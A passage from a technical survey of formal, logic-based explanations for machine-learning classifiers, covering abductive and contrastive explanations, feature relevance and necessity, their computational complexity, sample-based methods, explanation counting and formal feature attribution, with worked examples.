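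The results are averages over only ten images for the three-layer network and three for the seven-layer network. Both networks are also favourable cases, because their developers had trained them so that verifiers could prove them robust to changes of up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. A network of the same size with ordinary training would probably be much harder to explain. De Palma and colleagues call even the larger network small compared with those in many applications. Bassan and colleagues study neural additive models, whose one-input components are much easier to verify, and also note that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

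### Explaining internal features instead of pixels

Another way to avoid queries that take a lot of computation is to explain only the last part of the network. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, which are typical parts of training images, and then use a linear layer to turn the similarities into class scores.

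In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. One image has a similarity of 8 to the prototype of a royal penguin's beak, and it scores 115 for "royal" and 47 for "emperor". Such networks usually present the most similar prototypes as the explanation, here the beak. But another image has the same similarity to the beak and similarities of 6 and 7 to the two emperor prototypes. It still scores 115 for "royal" but 137 for "emperor", so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin.

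The last layer is a linear classifier, so we can sort the drops. If each similarity could range independently from 0 to 8, the smallest explanation would fix three of them: the strong match with the royal beak and the weak matches with both emperor prototypes. In a real network the similarities are not independent, so Soria and colleagues limit them using the triangle inequality, which takes simple arithmetic and no solver. For example, if a part of the image is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the part must be between 4 and 6 away from the second.

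The guarantee covers every image that meets the condition, however different its pixels are. But the condition applies to the network's internal measurements, and the explanation doesn't show which pixels produce them.

### Checking against a sample

A third concession is to check only a finite set of inputs, as in the dataset method of Cooper and Amgoud. The network can then be any size, because the program needs only its outputs. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), show that these explanations are much like those of a decision tree. Each sampled input of another class gives a weak CXp, the set of features in which it differs from the instance. All CXps can therefore be listed in polynomial time, but a prediction can have exponentially many AXps, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

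They also find one AXp faster than Cooper and Amgoud. For each weak CXp, the algorithm stores how many of its features are still fixed. Freeing a feature lowers the count of every weak CXp that contains it, and if any count reaches zero, the algorithm fixes the feature again. It goes through the table of differences once, so the time is proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features. Cooper and Amgoud's method takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the square of the number of features.

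In one of their examples, a sample contains seven of the 16 possible inputs with four yes/no features. The instance has all four features equal to 1 and gets class 1. Four sampled inputs get class 0, and the CXps are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_4\}$, so the AXps are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$. With all 16 inputs, $\{x_1\}$ is no longer sufficient, because the input $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0, x_3 = x_4 = 1$ gets class 0, and the AXps become $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$. Adding data can show that an explanation needs more features but cannot show that it has too many.

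In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) look for short explanations with a heuristic that favours features separating the instance from many sampled inputs of other classes. In tests on 35 datasets, their explanations had 2.48 features on average, compared with 2.36 for the smallest possible, and took less than a second to compute. They may be so short partly because they only have to hold on the sampled inputs. With 30 yes/no features, a sample of 10,000 inputs contains about one in 100,000 of the inputs that an ordinary AXp has to cover.

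## Answering questions about all explanations without listing them

An auditor who suspects that a lender's classifier uses applicants' age wants to know whether age occurs in any explanation of a refusal. The auditor can't read all the explanations if there are trillions of them. A feature is *relevant* for a prediction if it occurs in at least one AXp, and *necessary* if it occurs in every AXp. A program can test both properties without listing the AXps, although testing relevance is hard for many kinds of model.

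### Testing relevance on a tree

By hitting-set duality, a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp. Huang and colleagues therefore test whether a feature is relevant in a decision tree by looking for it in the list of CXps, which a program can produce in polynomial time. In the tablet tree, student status and income occur only in non-minimal candidates, so both are irrelevant to the earlier customer's prediction.

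If a feature is irrelevant, removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set. Another feature, such as a postcode, may still be a proxy for it.

An auditor may also ask whether any single explanation uses both age and sex. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, use the fact that each feature of an AXp hits some CXp that no other feature of that AXp hits. For each feature in question, their algorithm picks a CXp that contains it and frees the other features of that CXp. It then checks whether the remaining features still hit every CXp. If some choice of CXps passes this check, deletion extracts an AXp that contains all the features in question. In the two-pair tree, $x_1$ and $y_1$ are both relevant, but no AXp contains both, because $\{x_1, y_1\}$ is the only CXp that contains either feature.

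The number of choices multiplies with each additional feature the auditor asks about. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of these features, but the problem is NP-complete when the auditor can ask about arbitrarily many.

### Where relevance becomes hard to test

For explanation graphs in general, Huang and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature $t$ is relevant is in NP. An AXp containing $t$ proves that it is relevant. Checking the proof takes one graph search to confirm that the set is sufficient and one per feature to confirm that the feature can't be removed. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* shows that any sufficient set that becomes insufficient when $t$ is removed is also a proof. Two checks are enough, because every AXp inside such a set must contain $t$.

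Finding such a set can still be hard. For monotone classifiers, the paper reuses the construction from the proof that listing is hard, in which each variable of a formula has a pair of features. It adds a feature $t$ so that satisfying the formula leads to acceptance only if $t = 1$. For the all-ones instance, every AXp other than the pairs contains $t$, so $t$ is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

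For free decision diagrams, the proof gives each occurrence of a variable in the formula its own feature, so that no path tests a feature twice. The diagram tests $t$ first. If $t = 1$, it accepts when every condition of the formula holds, and if $t = 0$, it accepts when two occurrences of the same variable contradict each other. In the instance, $t = 1$ and every occurrence makes its condition true. An AXp includes $t$ only if the occurrences it fixes are consistent, in which case they give a satisfying assignment. The two halves of the diagram test features in different orders, so the proof doesn't cover OBDDs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes list the question for OBDDs as open.

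For formulas in disjunctive normal form, Huang and colleagues place relevance at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In their proof sketch, they give each condition of a contradictory formula a switch and ask which switches belong to a minimal contradictory set. They treat the switches as the only features, but the formula's own variables are also features of the classifier, and an explanation could fix those.

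A variant of the monotone construction avoids this problem. It starts from the question of whether some choice of values for variables $y$ makes an "or" of "ands" true for all values of other variables $z$. Each $y$ variable gets a pair of features, and each $z$ variable gets one. If both features in any pair are 1, the class is A. Otherwise, the class depends on the feature $t$. If $t = 1$, the class is A when the formula is true, and if $t = 0$, it is A when at least one $z$ feature is 1. For the all-ones instance, a sufficient set that fixes a $z$ feature doesn't need $t$, because $t = 0$ also gives A. An AXp that contains $t$ can therefore fix only $y$ features besides $t$, and these must make the formula true for all values of the $z$ features.

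Random forests and neural networks can represent any "or" of "ands" compactly, so relevance is at least as hard for them.

For linear classifiers, deciding whether a feature is relevant can be harder than finding a smallest AXp. In the earlier example with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, the drops of the fixed features had to add up to at least 6. The feature with drop 1 is needed only if the other fixed drops add up to exactly 5, as they do in $\{5, 1\}$ and $\{3, 2, 1\}$. Checking whether such a set exists is the NP-complete subset-sum problem again, although it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. On decision trees, finding a smallest AXp is the harder task.

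| Classifier with yes/no features | Is a feature relevant? | Is a feature necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| free decision diagram, d-DNNF | NP-complete | polynomial |
| monotone classifier | NP-complete | polynomial |
| linear classifier | NP-complete | polynomial |
| disjunctive normal form, random forest, neural network | complete for the second level | polynomial |

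### Solvers for the hard cases

For d-DNNFs, *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* describes the shortened proof as a propositional formula with two copies of the circuit. One copy requires the chosen features to be sufficient, and the other requires them to be insufficient once $t$ is free. The experiments used SDDs learned from 11 data sets, with 3,704 to 9,472 nodes and 183 to 513 features. The average time per query was below 23 seconds on every data set, but the slowest query took almost 16 minutes. All tested predictions were class 0, because explaining class 1 requires a circuit for the negated function.

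On these data sets, between 85% and 100% of the features tested were relevant. With so many relevant features, an auditor who finds that a protected feature occurs in some explanation learns little about how much that feature matters.

For monotone classifiers, a SAT solver proposes sets of features that contain $t$, and the program checks each set by evaluating the classifier. If a set is insufficient, later proposals must include at least one feature outside it. If it is sufficient even without $t$, later proposals must leave out at least one of its other features. The search ends when a set is sufficient with $t$ but not without it, or when no proposals remain.

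Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1 and ignores $x_4$. For the all-ones instance, six proposals are enough to show that $x_4$ is irrelevant. Three of them combine $x_4$ with one other feature and are insufficient. The rest combine it with two other features, which are already sufficient without $x_4$. On five data sets, this method never needed more than 291 solver calls, and the longest query took 40 seconds. At least 97% of the time was spent evaluating the classifier, a neural network designed to be monotonic.

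### Necessary features

A feature is necessary exactly when it is a CXp by itself. If changing it alone can change the class, every AXp must include it. If it can't, the other features together are sufficient, so some subset of them is an AXp. A single sufficiency check with only this feature free therefore determines whether it is necessary.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that this check is easy even for models whose sufficiency check is hard in general. For a yes/no feature, the program flips the value and evaluates the model once, so finding all the necessary features of a neural network's prediction takes one evaluation per feature. For a numeric feature in a tree or forest, the program only has to try one value from each interval between the thresholds. A numeric feature in a neural network is harder to check, because the network's output can have exponentially many pieces as that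 feature varies and the others stay fixed.

The two-pair tree has no necessary features for the all-ones instance, since no single change leads to class B. In the orchid tree, only $x_4$ is necessary. Audemard and colleagues computed necessary and relevant features for the trees they learned from data. The table gives averages for the number of yes/no features and medians for the rest:

| Data set | Yes/no features | Features in one AXp | Necessary | Relevant |
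|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 46 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| recidivism | 148 | 14 | 6 | 60 |
| farm-ads | 265 | 20 | 16 | 73 |
| lending loan | 1,131 | 16 | 8 | 226 |
| adult | 2,975 | 16 | 7 | 263 |

On the farm-ads data, a typical AXp consists mostly of necessary features, so most of its features also appear in every other explanation of the same prediction. On the adult data, more than half of the features in a typical AXp could differ in another explanation.

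An auditor of the whole model can ask whether a feature is *useful*, which Capdevielle and Cifuentes define to mean that changing the feature alone changes the class of at least one input. Equivalently, the feature is necessary for at least one prediction. Any feature that is relevant for some prediction is useful. If an AXp contains $t$, some input agrees with the instance on the rest of the AXp but gets another class, and resetting $t$ to its original value restores the class. A feature that isn't useful therefore occurs in no explanation of any prediction.

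They also score each feature by the number of inputs for which it is useful, which takes quadratic time on a decision tree. In the two-pair tree, $x_1$ and $y_1$ can each change the class of 8 of the 16 inputs, while $x_2$ and $y_2$ can each change the class of only 4.

### A language for such questions

New questions about explanations usually require new algorithms. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a query language in which users state their question as a logical formula. A formula can compare sets of fixed feature values by inclusion and size, and test whether all inputs that match a set get the same class. Relevance and necessity are fixed queries, and users can combine them, for example to check whether age occurs in some explanations but not all.

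If the sufficiency check takes polynomial time, as it does for decision trees and d-DNNFs, each query needs a number of SAT solver calls that doesn't grow with the size of the model. This bound doesn't cover random forests or neural networks, whose sufficiency checks are hard. An earlier language, FOIL, had no such bound. Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, FOIL has a query that is hard for that level even on decision trees. FOIL also cannot express whether an AXp is a smallest one.

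### Counting explanations

Relevance doesn't distinguish a feature that occurs in one AXp from one that occurs in nearly all of them. Audemard and colleagues define the *explanatory importance* of a feature as the share of explanations that contain it. To compute it for the AXps of a tree, they turn the CXps into a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one to one to the AXps. The formula requires that the fixed features hit every CXp, and that each fixed feature is the only one to hit some CXp. The compiler D4 turns the formula into a d-DNNF, on which counting takes one pass. Counting again with a given feature fixed gives the number of AXps that contain it.

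For the two-pair tree, the formula requires exactly one fixed feature in each pair, which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ AXps. If $x_1$ is fixed, only the choice in the second pair remains, which gives two AXps. The importance of $x_1$ is therefore 1/2, as it is for the other three features. With more pairs, each feature still occurs in half of the AXps.

Audemard and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per prediction. All the counts finished on 87 of the 90 data sets, with a median time of at most one second, even on the loan data with its trillions of AXps. On the other three data sets, the program ran out of time for 203 of 1,000 predictions on adult, 150 of 1,000 on bank marketing and 336 of 1,000 on bank.

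The compiled formula can be exponentially large, and no method is likely to avoid the worst case. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting the AXps that contain a given feature is #P-complete, even for decision trees over yes/no features. In their proof, each link of a network becomes a CXp, so the AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every link. Counting these sets is known to be #P-complete. Adding a separate link between two new points $v$ and $w$ makes the AXps that contain $v$ correspond exactly to the AXps of the original network. Deciding whether at least $k$ AXps contain a feature takes polynomial time for any fixed $k$, but the exponent grows with $k$.

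### Formal feature attribution

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) uses the same share of AXps as a score for any classifier, under the name *formal feature attribution* (FFA). Unlike LIME and SHAP scores, FFA is defined exactly in terms of AXps. A weighted version accounts for their sizes by giving a feature $1/k$ for each AXp of size $k$ that contains it, then averaging over all AXps. In the orchid tree, with the AXps $\{x_1, x_4\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, the ordinary score is 1 for $x_4$ and 1/2 for each of the others. The weighted score is 5/12 for $x_4$, 1/4 for $x_1$, and 1/6 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$.

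Deciding whether a feature's score is above zero is the same as deciding its relevance, so exact scores are infeasible to compute for many models. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes the approximate version as using only part of the list of AXps. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) suggests listing CXps first for a quick estimate, but listing AXps directly for the exact score. Each CXp proves at least that all its features have scores above zero.

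A partial list can give misleading scores, however, because it is not a random sample. If a program stops after finding $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, y_2\}$ in the two-pair tree, it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $y_1$ a score of 0, although both scores should be 1/2. An auditor relying on these scores would wrongly conclude that $y_1$ occurs in no explanation.

Even exact scores don't show which features appear together in an AXp. A classifier that returns A if $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ or $y_1 = y_2 = 1$ has only two AXps for the all-ones instance, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{y_1, y_2\}$. Every feature scores 1/2, as in the two-pair tree, although $\{x_1, y_2\}$ is sufficient for the tree but not for this classifier.

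A feature that guarantees the prediction by itself can also have a tiny score. Suppose a classifier approves an application if $a = 1$, or if $b = 1$ and at least ten of twenty other features are 1. For the all-ones instance, $\{a\}$ is one AXp, and the other 184,756 each consist of $b$ and ten of the twenty features. The score of $a$ is about 0.000005, while that of $b$ is almost 1.

With CXps the ranking is reversed. Every CXp contains $a$, because no application with $a = 1$ is refused, while only one of the 167,961 contains $b$. Audemard and colleagues define explanatory importance for both kinds of explanation, and computing the CXp version on a decision tree takes only polynomial time.
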